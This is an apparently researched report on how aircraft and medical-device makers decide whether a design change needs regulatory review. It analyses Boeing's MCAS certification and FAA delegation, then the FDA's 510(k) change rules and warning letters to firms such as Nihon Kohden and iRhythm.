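Boeing designed the 737 when passengers usually boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so the aircraft sits low. The engines on the model before the MAX cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The House Transportation Committee explains that Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up to make them fit. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle pushed the nose up further. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules call for a smooth response.

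Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory and turned to software. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

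On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

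Other things also went wrong before the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had fitted the refurbished sensor to the aircraft the day before. On the next flight, an extra pilot in the cockpit identified the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the log how they had done it. A crew that recognised the fault could therefore survive it, but the next day's crew was less likely to recognise it because Boeing had taken MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

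### A new function, or part of an old one?

The FAA had already found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the classification that mattered for MCAS was whether Boeing presented it as a new function. A new function could lead the FAA to keep more of the certification work itself, or to write an "issue paper", a document about a particular feature of the aircraft. If a function looked familiar, the FAA had less reason to do either, and pilots who already flew the older 737 might need no extra training.

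One of Boeing's main goals for the 737 MAX was that pilots of the previous model could move to it without simulator training. In early May 2013, the MAX's chief project engineer listed the addition of MCAS among his concerns about meeting that goal. In 2014, according to a letter from the leaders of the House Transportation Committee, Boeing was marketing the MAX to airlines as needing no simulator training, years before the FAA decided whether to require it.

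Later that month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the function. The company's compliance database records their concern that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. They considered dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

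An email of 7 June 2013 summarised the outcome. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group would therefore use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A presentation to the European regulator would describe it the same way. The group also agreed to check the plan with an authorized representative, a member of Boeing's ODA unit, who approved it.

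Boeing disputes this interpretation of the episode. In September 2020, its chief counsel for regulatory and legislative affairs wrote to the committee that the company had not hidden MCAS. According to the counsel, Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about it over many years, had used its name and expressly called it new. The counsel added that the team had decided to keep the name at the end of the 2013 discussion.

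The House Transportation Committee answered that the meeting had been about how to tell the FAA about MCAS, not whether to. The team had kept the name MCAS for internal use. As far as the committee could tell, the representative and the team's manager had also accepted the rest of the plan, including how to describe MCAS to outsiders. After both crashes, Boeing's chief executive still told Congress in writing that MCAS was an extension of Speed Trim.

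The committee has the stronger case in this exchange, but its concessions limit what it can prove. It accepts that some of Boeing's documents did call MCAS new, that MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim system, and that no senior official attended the meeting. It also says it is difficult to know whether Boeing's later silence towards pilots was deception or poor judgement. The records do establish that the team chose its words because of cost, training and certification work, none of which bears on whether the function was new.

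MCAS was clearly new in some ways. No commercial aircraft had used it before, and the Indonesian accident investigators noted that it moved the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim did. Boeing had put an earlier version on a military refuelling tanker, but that version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX version had none of these safeguards.

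The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international review of 2019, concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as novel. The reviewers believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required an issue paper if they had known the details, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. None of the 88 issue papers on the FAA's list for the MAX specifically addresses MCAS.

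That conclusion depends on a guess about what FAA engineers would have noticed. Boeing's engineers knew far more about MCAS and decided it was acceptable. But the FAA's engineers would have reviewed it without having to protect a sales promise about simulators.

### The redesign of March 2016

As first designed, MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions that airliners do not normally meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a new version that could act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

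At 11.16 that morning, about three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. He described it as operating far outside normal flight. This was a fair description of the old version, and the official, who did not know there was a new one, agreed. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the new version.

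Other people at the FAA did know about the wider operating range. Boeing told the committee that it had shared this with regulators "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had watched the new version during certification flights. The presentation that Boeing's leaders saw on 30 March included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new version in a simulator in June and in the air in July. The inspector general confirmed part of Boeing's account. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the auditors' report that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training said they did not.

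Those engineers depended on documents, and the main ones on MCAS belonged to two certification plans, one for the elevator and stabilizer controls and one for the autopilot and related systems. Boeing's chief project engineer told committee staff that a change to MCAS would require updated certification plans. The 2019 reviewers found that the plans had not kept up with the redesign. Neither the plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described what the redesigned MCAS did at low speed.

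Boeing also revised its assessment of how dangerous an MCAS failure would be, but did not submit the revision to the FAA, according to The Columbian. The danger depended heavily on how quickly the pilot reacted. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without reason, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would typically respond in about four seconds. From 2015 it recorded both figures in an internal document. It updated the document six times without giving the FAA the ten-second result, which no rule specifically required it to disclose.

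The four-second assumption supported a less critical safety rating, which allowed Boeing to avoid more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The rating also did not require a second sensor.

Boeing's failures in 2013 and 2016 were different in kind. In 2013, employees chose how to describe MCAS based on how much review the description would bring. In 2016, Boeing redesigned the function, and the people who most needed to know did not hear about it. Boeing may never have formally decided that the redesign was too small to report, but leaving the plans as they were had the same effect as calling it minor.

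The FAA does not seem to think this failure broke any rule. After the Lion Air crash, the agency reviewed how it had certified MCAS and found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no "noncompliances". The FAA never finalised the review, and the committee read only a draft. If the draft was right, a manufacturer could quadruple the reach of a flight-control function a year before certification, leave the plans unchanged and still comply. Requiring approval does little good unless someone has a clear duty to report changes made while the approval is pending.

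### What the FAA did with what it knew

The FAA made poor use of the information it had, though better information from Boeing would have helped. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the new MCAS while some engineers at the same agency did not. The 2019 reviewers described the information as fragmented and scattered among disconnected groups. The Department of Transportation OIG added in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

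The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013, 79 of 91 by November 2016, and all of them by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In 2015 the FAA decided that it would itself approve the safety analysis of the stabilizer system, and it had also kept approval of the autoflight system analysis. Both analyses dealt with MCAS. But in December 2016 the FAA accepted Boeing's latest version of the stabilizer analysis and left the approval to Boeing's ODA unit. In January 2017 it rejected the autoflight analysis because some information needed correcting, and in the same step it authorised the unit to approve the corrected version.

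The timing may partly explain this. Boeing gave the FAA its formal risk assessment of MCAS only a few months before certification, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. FAA managers told the auditors that this was not unusual. If so, the agency routinely receives the most important safety documents when little time is left to change anything.

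Keeping approval of the documents within the FAA might not have been enough, however. The FAA's draft review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone. An FAA engineer with the authority to reject the assessment might have sent it back for that reason, or might have approved it.

Some FAA staff doubted that they could stand up to Boeing. Shepardson, reporting on a survey of the agency's employees while the MAX was grounded, quoted one who compared meetings with the company to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". At the hearing recorded in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's chair said that many of the FAA's technical experts and safety inspectors believed their managers often sided with Boeing. These perceptions do not show that a manager overruled anyone about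 MCAS.

The FAA's misjudgement after the Lion Air crash is harder to blame on missing information. The agency knew enough about MCAS to estimate the danger, but it misjudged how long the fix could wait. It calculated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the flaw went uncorrected, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA had sent pilots an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS by name, and it was still letting the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software when the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened.

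### Pressure on the representatives

The history of MCAS partly supports the case for drawing on company engineers' expertise. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Faulty readings from a single sensor later set off MCAS in both crashes.

In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer recommended looking into it further. Another colleague asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong and was told that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Attendees at a meeting on 22 June concluded that the system did not need to be redesigned because other systems would also react to the failure. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with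 well-understood techniques.

Any large engineering project produces many worried emails, and after an accident investigators naturally pick out the ones that proved correct. This email still matters because it shows that a representative saw the flaw more than a year before certification, while colleagues at the company settled the question. Delegation had given the regulator someone with the necessary knowledge, but no reliable way to learn of that person's doubts.

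A survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, suggests why a representative might let such a question drop. More than 520 members of Boeing's ODA unit took part. According to the House Transportation Committee, which received the results from a whistleblower, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once.

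According to the letter from the leaders of the House Transportation Committee, 29 per cent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both a company expert and the FAA's representative.

Boeing's chief executive emphasised a different result, that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing how to report pressure is little help to someone who is afraid to do it. The survey is also limited as evidence about the MAX. Bloomberg notes that it covered people working on a range of airliners, and it recorded their perceptions, so it doesn't show how many findings changed because of pressure.

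The pressure seems to have continued after the first crash. In Boeing's 2019 survey, 44 per cent of the safety engineers reported undue pressure from management, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, and later proposed a $1.25 million fine. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator trials of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even during the tests for returning the MAX to service.

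### What the reforms reach

A reform that fixes one of these failures can leave the others in place. An honest description in 2013 might have led to an issue paper, and updated plans in 2016 would have reached the certification engineers. Neither would have made the FAA's offices share information with each other or stopped the agency from delegating the final safety analyses.

Congress responded in December 2020 with an act to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft, which included the order to review the changed product rule. As written, the FAA's 2023 policy on changes to safety-critical information should now cover a redesign like that of March 2016. But the manufacturer must still recognise that the information is safety-critical and that the alteration is material, and in 2016 Boeing's experts believed that pilots would cope.

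Progress inside the FAA is mixed. In 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations on aircraft certification and the oversight of Boeing's ODA, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The inspector general's web page still lists two as open. One is to update the changed product rule to cover exceptions and new technology in old designs. The other is to introduce formal records of approvals by the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that agreed to take MCAS out of the manual, along with written details of flight tests and more consistent procedures between offices. Such records might have revealed that the official approving the manual and the staff testing the aircraft had different versions of MCAS in mind.

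The same audit found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough. Boeing had created a new organisation in 2020 to investigate safety concerns and complaints of undue pressure. In the follow-up to the 2019 survey, 49 per cent of the engineers said that interference by management had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had worsened. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents still expressed concern about retaliation. The responses suggest some improvement, but Boeing commissioned the research, and people who fear retaliation may also be wary of an employer's questionnaire.

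The 2020 act also ordered an outside study of safety at Boeing, which came out in February 2024, a month after an emergency door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX (Fortune, 2024). Boeing responded to the study by saying that it had taken important steps to foster a safety culture in which employees felt able to speak up. Accident investigators had found that bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing after repairs at Boeing's factory. This was a different sort of problem from MCAS, since the approved design included the bolts and the factory had left them out.

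### Certificates in alternating weeks

The most visible change in Boeing's delegated powers is that the FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. Each aircraft needs this certificate when it leaves the production line, to confirm that it is safe to operate. Boeing lost the authority to issue them for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality. It kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

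In September 2025, the FAA began a trial in which it and Boeing issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the agency reported that production quality findings were comparable whoever issued the certificates. Boeing therefore regained the task for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026, as FAA (2026) announced.

Alternating weeks was a sensible design because the aircraft came from the same production lines over the same months, so a large gap between the two sets of findings would have been hard to attribute to differences between the aircraft. The comparison also gave the FAA more evidence than regulators usually have when they decide whether to trust a delegate. However, the announcement gives no figures and does not state how large a gap would have led the FAA to refuse. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the agency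 was comparing the results.

More importantly, the trial tested production, not the classification of design changes. The person issuing an airworthiness certificate checks whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is in a safe condition. Decisions about whether the design deserves approval, and whether its maker has been candid about what is new in it, come much earlier. A correctly built MAX in 2017 would have matched its approved design, which included an MCAS that relied on a single sensor, and an inspector from either side could have certified it.

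To learn whether Boeing now classifies changes correctly, the FAA would have to ask its own engineers to judge design changes that Boeing had called minor, or functions it had described as familiar, without showing them Boeing's answer. The evidence the FAA gave for its July 2026 decision includes no such comparison.

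## How does a medical device maker decide that a change needs no new clearance?

Boeing's authorized representatives belong to a unit that the FAA supervises, but an American medical device maker classifies its changes without any such delegate. If it decides that a change is small, it does not notify the FDA.

Under section 807.81(a)(3) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a maker must file a new 510(k) when it is about to change a device significantly in its design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. That covers any change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, and any "major change or modification" in intended use. Gonzalez and Mullen (2025), in *Warning Letters*, call this one of the greyest areas in device regulation and note that manufacturers must make the decision "in the first instance".

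### The flowcharts

The FDA's 2017 guidance turns the rule into a series of flowcharts. They are not binding, but Gonzalez and Mullen report that companies often copy them into their formal procedures.

The maker first asks whether it is making the change to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance because patients have been hurt. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k). A repair to a dangerous fault can fail or create another fault, which is a reason to review it even though the review puts a hurdle in front of the repair. This test is weak because only the maker knows why it is making the change. If it describes the same new code as routine maintenance, it moves on to the next question. Boeing's employees similarly hoped for an easier review by describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim.

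The maker then works through separate charts for labelling, technology and materials. On the labelling chart, a change from prescription to over-the-counter sale leads to a new 510(k), while a new warning usually does not. Question B2 on the technology chart covers changes to a device's control mechanism, operating principle or energy type, nearly all of which need a new 510(k). Later questions cover sterilization, packaging and other design changes, and whether the change affects how people use the device or creates new risks.

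Testing is the last step. If the tests produce unexpected results, the maker must reconsider a decision not to file a new 510(k). But if the maker has already concluded that the change could significantly affect safety, the FDA requires a new 510(k) even when every test succeeds.

Software has its own chart, with four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
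2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control, or alter a safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance?

The maker usually need only document the change if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, and usually needs a new 510(k) if the answer to either of the others is yes. "Significant harm" covers death, permanent impairment and any injury that needs professional treatment. Makers can't estimate the probability of a software failure with the usual statistical methods, so the FDA tells them to judge a risk by its severity alone when they can't estimate the likelihood of harm.

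Two of the FDA's examples concern a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree. In the first, the maker wants fewer false stops, so it lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. The maker concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe, but it must file because it has altered a safeguard. In the second, the maker reduces false stops by calculating the movement better and keeps the old limit, so the change passes the third question.

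The oxygen monitor with the twelve-second filter resembles the first robot because its maker reduces false alarms by accepting a later warning of a real fall in oxygen. The company would probably have to file at the third question, before considering whether a few seconds matter to the monitor's clinical performance. It would have a much better case for not filing if it found a filter that removed false alarms without delaying real ones.

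Gonzalez and Mullen say few of the examples are this useful. They complain that in many of the general guidance's examples, it is obvious whether the change needs new clearance.

### The letter to file

A maker that decides a change needs no new 510(k) records its reasons in a letter to file. The maker doesn't send this letter to anyone, but must show it to an FDA investigator who asks.

The FDA wants the letter to describe the device, the change and the reason for it, and to compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared. The maker should also list the relevant questions from the guidance, explain its answers instead of just ticking "yes" or "no", cite supporting documents such as the risk analysis, and sign and date the assessment. A trivial change, such as a new company name on the label, needs only a short record.

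The guidance includes a specimen letter about a tube that surgeons insert into blood vessels during heart bypass operations. A supplier has stopped making the coated guidewire that comes with the tube, so the company switches to an uncoated one. In the letter, the company explains that the steel is the same, that the tip of the old wire was already uncoated, and that it has had no trouble with rust. It concludes that no new 510(k) is needed. A company with good reasoning can therefore approve a change on its own signature, even to something that enters a patient's bloodstream.

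The FDA may learn of some of these changes later, because a maker's next 510(k) for the device should also describe earlier changes to anything that the original filing would have covered. But that next filing could be years away, and it happens only if the maker decides that some other change needs one.

A badly argued letter can lead to a new 510(k) even if the change is harmless. Gonzalez and Mullen found that the FDA sometimes demands one because the maker's file lacks the data to show that the change is insignificant.

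### The dispute over "could"

The FDA first published guidance on the rule in 1997. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency expressed concern in August 2010 that makers were filing only for changes that do significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and not for all changes that could. It issued a new draft on 27 July 2011. Two days later, FDAnews' *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Device Changes Guidance, Industry Reacts* (2011) reported industry warnings that device makers might leave the United States.

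A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, said the draft would require a 510(k) for many changes that companies had handled with a letter to file, and would not lift the requirement for any change that already needed one. An executive of AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, later told the trade magazine MD+DI that the draft could have tripled the number of filings. She also objected that it "shifted the decision making from the company to the reviewer".

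The prediction of a threefold increase came from an interested party, but her other objection explains why the threshold mattered so much. If the FDA lowers the threshold, more changes go to an official and the maker decides fewer itself.

In April 2012 the head of the FDA's device centre said that the agency had not meant to force more filings and would issue a revised draft, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal* (2012). According to RAPS, Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw the original draft that July, in the FDA Safety and Innovation Act, but according to Medtech Insight's *News In Brief*, the FDA withdrew it before Congress legislated. The act also gave the agency 18 months to report to Congress on when a modified device should need a 510(k), according to a notice in the Federal Register (2014).

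According to BioWorld, the FDA promised in that report only "targeted revisions to the 1997 guidance" and said it would rely more on its existing quality rules. The agency issued a second draft in 2016 and finalized it in October 2017. Hunt and Mullen (2017), in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, reassured companies that the result was "at its core" very similar to the 1997 version. The industry had largely kept the old threshold, and the word "could" stayed because it is in the regulation.

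### The Silence Alarms button

Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, in Irvine, California, makes Next Generation NetKonnect, software that monitors patients and sounds an alarm when it detects an abnormal heart rhythm. The FDA cleared it on 29 July 2022, and on 22 October the company changed the software so that users could enable a function called Silence Alarms.

The company did assess the change. It answered "No" to B2, the question about control mechanisms. It concluded that the new function would not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and wrote a letter to file.

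An FDA investigator visited on 23 and 24 February 2026, and the agency sent its warning letter, *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026), on 12 June. The FDA wrote that the answer at B2 should have been "Yes" because the function changes how the user controls the device and could stop alarms from working as the user intends, so staff might miss a life-threatening condition. In the agency's view, the company had needed a new 510(k) in 2022 and had been selling the altered software without one.

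The FDA's conclusion is easier to defend than its reasoning about B2. Its general guidance defines a control mechanism as "the manner by which the actions of a device are directed" and gives examples of large redesigns, such as replacing the pneumatic control of a breathing device with electronics. The guidance covers how a device presents alarms to its user under a later question, B5, on other design changes. An honest reader could therefore have answered "No" at B2, but should then have reached the questions about risk under B5, and a button that can silence a warning of a dangerous heart rhythm plainly affects risk.

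The general guidance was the wrong document for this change, because it refers software changes to a companion guidance. One example there, in which a "snooze" button on a dialysis machine needs only documentation, might have encouraged the company. But that button silences a low-risk alarm, which sounds again after a set time. A closer match is an infusion pump whose maker replaces one blockage alarm with two more specific ones. The FDA wants a new 510(k) for that change because the alarm protects patients from significant harm. Under either document, the company should probably have filed a new 510(k), though perhaps not because of the answer the FDA singled out.

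This matters because other makers will look to the letter for guidance. If every new way for a user to control a device changes its control mechanism, then the dialysis button does too, and the FDA's own example is wrong. *A note too far* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, advises makers of monitoring devices to assume that the answer at B2 is "Yes" for anything that alters how users control alarms. Innolitics sells reviews of such decisions, but the advice is prudent after this letter.

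The warning letter gives only the FDA's side and mentions no injured patient. It also does not explain how long the function silenced an alarm or whether the screen still showed a warning, and both would affect how dangerous the change was.

The FDA also objected to the company's promise of "device-agnostic compatibility" in its labelling. Managers told the investigator this meant that the software could run on any brand of ordinary computer and take readings from other manufacturers' devices. The FDA had cleared it to take readings only from Nihon Kohden's own devices. The agency called this a major change in intended use, because untested equipment could feed the software wrong measurements. The letter describes an assessment of the alarm function but none of this change. A flowchart can help a company classify a change only if someone there recognises that there is one.

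The altered software had been in use for more than three years when the investigator arrived in 2026. The FDA may have had an earlier chance to find the problem. An index entry, Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1208893*, lists a device inspection of the company on 13 June 2023, less than eight months after the change. The entry omits the inspection's scope and outcome, so it is unclear whether the 2023 investigator saw the letter to file or whether the inspection ended without action.

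The FDA gave the company fifteen business days to explain how it would correct the violations and prevent similar ones, or why it believed it had committed none. If the company failed to deal with the violations adequately, the agency could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker can settle some of these questions before it makes a change. In a predetermined change control plan, it describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA agrees which may proceed without a new 510(k). Innolitics points out that the maker has to negotiate the plan as part of a clearance, so it can't use one to excuse a change it has already made.

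The 2017 guidance contains more limited versions of the idea. A maker can usually extend a product's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it uses a test method from an earlier cleared filing. For diagnostic tests on samples such as blood, the original 510(k) can include a protocol for evaluating expected changes. The maker probably doesn't need to file again if it follows the protocol and the results meet the set criteria. But the FDA adds two conditions, and the maker still has to decide what "significantly" means in each: performance must not have changed significantly from what the maker claimed, and testing must not reveal new or significantly modified risks.

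Suppose an official had approved a plan that let the oxygen monitor's maker average readings over up to ten seconds, provided that the alarm still sounded within a fixed time when tested on a set of recorded emergencies. The company could then move from six seconds to nine, run the test and release the update. Twelve seconds would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to go back to the flowchart. Even at nine, it would have to judge whether the old recordings still resembled its patients, and whether the new filter had affected another alarm that the test did not cover. The company itself would decide whether it had kept within the approved limits.

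Innolitics believes that a well-drafted plan could have authorised both of Nihon Kohden's changes. This is plausible for the alarm function, which came so soon after the clearance that the company may already have had it in mind. The FDA could have set conditions, such as a limit on how long an alarm could be silenced, before the company had a release ready. Compatibility with any manufacturer's equipment would be harder to approve in advance, because nobody can list every device that a hospital might connect. The plan would need to specify a test that each new device must pass, and the company would probably run that test itself.

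## How often does the FDA overrule device makers, and how does it find out?

A device maker's decision that a change needs no new 510(k) stands unless the FDA disagrees, which it rarely does in public. By the most detailed recent count, the agency sends about fifteen warning letters a year over changes to devices it had already cleared or approved. That number doesn't show how often makers decide wrongly, because the FDA never sees many of their files and settles some disagreements in private.

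### How a wrong decision comes to light

The FDA usually finds out through an inspection. An investigator asks the company for records and may leave a list of observations called a Form 483. The company replies in writing, and the agency then decides whether to send a warning letter. The form does not commit the agency. For example, the observations in the one that investigators gave iRhythm, a maker of heart monitors, "do not represent a final Agency determination" (FDA, 2024).

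In 2023 the FDA sent a warning letter to ReNovo, which cleans and sterilizes used medical devices for resale. The company had clearance for certain models and had added others with narrower shafts and channels. *Every Little One, Every Little One*, an account of the case by the law firm AGG, says ReNovo had written letters to file to justify the additions. The FDA replied that the new models were harder to clean and that ReNovo had not evaluated how this could affect their performance. The agency can also learn of a change from a competitor's complaint, but AGG notes that this case arose from an inspection and that the warning letter mentions no such complaint.

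The FDA can find out about a change without inspecting the company that made it. *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes an inspection of React Health, which imports breathing machines developed by BMC Medical. The FDA apparently never inspected BMC, but it used its findings at React to accuse BMC of modifying the machines without new clearances.

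Adverse-event reports and recalls can also draw the FDA's attention to a device, because a maker that repairs a fault has usually changed something. The FDA reads advertising too. It was still checking iRhythm's website in February 2023, six months after an inspection ended, and quoted the site in its warning letter.

Investigators were already reading companies' change assessments and complaint records, but new quality rules that took effect in February 2026 may affect what they look for. According to Covington, the first published warning letter under the new rules went to Linemaster, a maker of foot pedals. The FDA alleged that Linemaster's risk-management procedure did not specify who approves the work, when to update it or how to take complaints into account. Letters to file often rely on the company's risk analysis, so this kind of criticism could weaken many of them at once.

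### Counting the warning letters

In July 2026 Innolitics, the consultancy that sells reviews of change decisions, collected every warning letter in the FDA's online database and used AI to classify them. Removing duplicates left 3,612 letters, 263 of them about medical devices. Innolitics found 64 of these in which the FDA objected that a maker had changed a cleared or approved device without the required submission. Fourteen of the 64 involved software, though in three of those the maker had changed only its claims about what the software could do.

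The number of letters rose from two in 2021 to sixteen in 2023 and has stayed at roughly fifteen a year since. Innolitics also reports that the share involving software is rising, from 7 of 40 letters in 2021–2024 to 7 of 24 since January 2025. But two fewer software letters in the later period would remove most of that increase.

Innolitics describes all 64 as cases in which a firm decided it needed no new submission and the FDA disagreed, but at least one may not fit that description. A company on the list advertised a cleared device for measuring grip strength as a way to screen for concussion, and it may never have thought of this as a change. The number of letters to file that the FDA publicly rejected is therefore probably below 64. Innolitics also doesn't report how accurately the AI read the letters, and the FDA blacks out technical details in some of them.

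In February 2025, the lawyers Gonzalez and Mullen identified more than eighty letters that appeared to cite companies for changes without clearance, twice as many as Innolitics finds up to the end of 2024. They may have applied a looser test or searched further back, since they note that the FDA's public database begins in 2020 and that commercial databases hold more. The law firm Covington found that six of the twelve device letters from the second quarter of 2026 involved modifications that the FDA said needed a new 510(k). This suggests that changing a device without clearance is a common reason for a warning letter, but it doesn't show how often companies make that mistake.

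Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many letters to file makers write and how many the FDA reads. Innolitics says, without giving a source, that the industry makes tens of thousands of these decisions a year, and concludes from the 64 rejections that the system works.

Suppose makers write 20,000 letters to file a year, or 110,000 over the five and a half years that Innolitics covers. Even if all 64 warning letters concerned a letter to file, the FDA would have rejected only about one in 1,700. But if investigators had read only 2,200 of those letters to file, the FDA would have rejected about one in 34 of the ones it read. Neither figure would be the true error rate. The second would be too high if investigators pick letters that look suspicious, and too low if companies fix some errors after a Form 483 without getting a warning letter.

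Innolitics warns that the letters are "the tip of the iceberg". They also probably over-represent changes that outsiders can see. The largest group concerns companies that expanded a device's intended use, mostly through marketing. This mistake may be more common than others, but it is also easier to detect, because anyone can read a company's website and few outsiders can tell when the company has changed its code.

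The same caution applies to AI. Innolitics found no warning letter to a company for retraining a cleared AI model under a letter to file. It suggests this may be because such devices are new and inspections lag years behind.

### An adjusted algorithm at iRhythm

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days and transmits abnormal rhythms to a monitoring centre. The FDA had cleared it for patients who did not need monitoring in real time. In September 2019 the company adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance, and wrote that it had made no changes "that would significantly affect any clinical outcome".

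FDA investigators inspected iRhythm in July and August 2022. Over the next six months the company sent seven written responses, some with more detail about its changes. The FDA's warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), followed in May 2023. In it, the agency applied its own flowchart and found that iRhythm should have answered "yes" at two points, because the adjustment changed a performance specification and because the company needed patient data to show that the algorithm still worked. An altered algorithm could miss an abnormal rhythm and leave a patient untreated. The FDA also wanted a new 510(k) for changes to the hardware and firmware.

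This looks mostly like honest disagreement. MedTech Dive reports that analysts who had spoken to iRhythm's management said the company still considered a letter to file appropriate. That evidence is second-hand, and a company in trouble has reason to defend itself. But iRhythm's wording suggests how it could have made an honest mistake. It wrote about what the change *would* do to patients, while the regulation covers anything a change *could* do to safety or effectiveness.

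iRhythm's marketing gives more reason to suspect a commercial motive. The company advertised the patch for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring", which would have widened its market beyond the patients named in the clearance. The FDA treated this as a major change in intended use. But it quoted no internal discussion of sales in its warning letter, so the motive remains a guess.

The letter also describes patient harm but does not attribute it to the algorithm. The patch stopped transmitting after 100 events triggered by the patient or 500 detected automatically. Complaints about this limit went back to at least 2019, and the records included two deaths and serious abnormal rhythms that were never reported to a doctor. The FDA faulted iRhythm for not explaining the limit to doctors and patients and for not acting on the complaints.

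On 21 October 2024, iRhythm (2024) announced a new clearance for changes "previously made via letter to file". If these included the change to the algorithm, the company had used the altered version for five years without clearance. Nine days later, iRhythm (2024) reported clearance for new design features and labelling that responded to the warning letter. The patch stayed on sale in between. The FDA's eventual acceptance of the earlier changes doesn't show that iRhythm was right to make them without asking.

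iRhythm may pay its investors more than it spent on the new filings. The *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a proposed $45 million payment, with a hearing set for 5 November 2026. The investors sued over what iRhythm told them about the patch's speed, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients, not over its letters to file. iRhythm denies wrongdoing, and the court has made no finding on the claims.

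### ICU Medical's safety repairs

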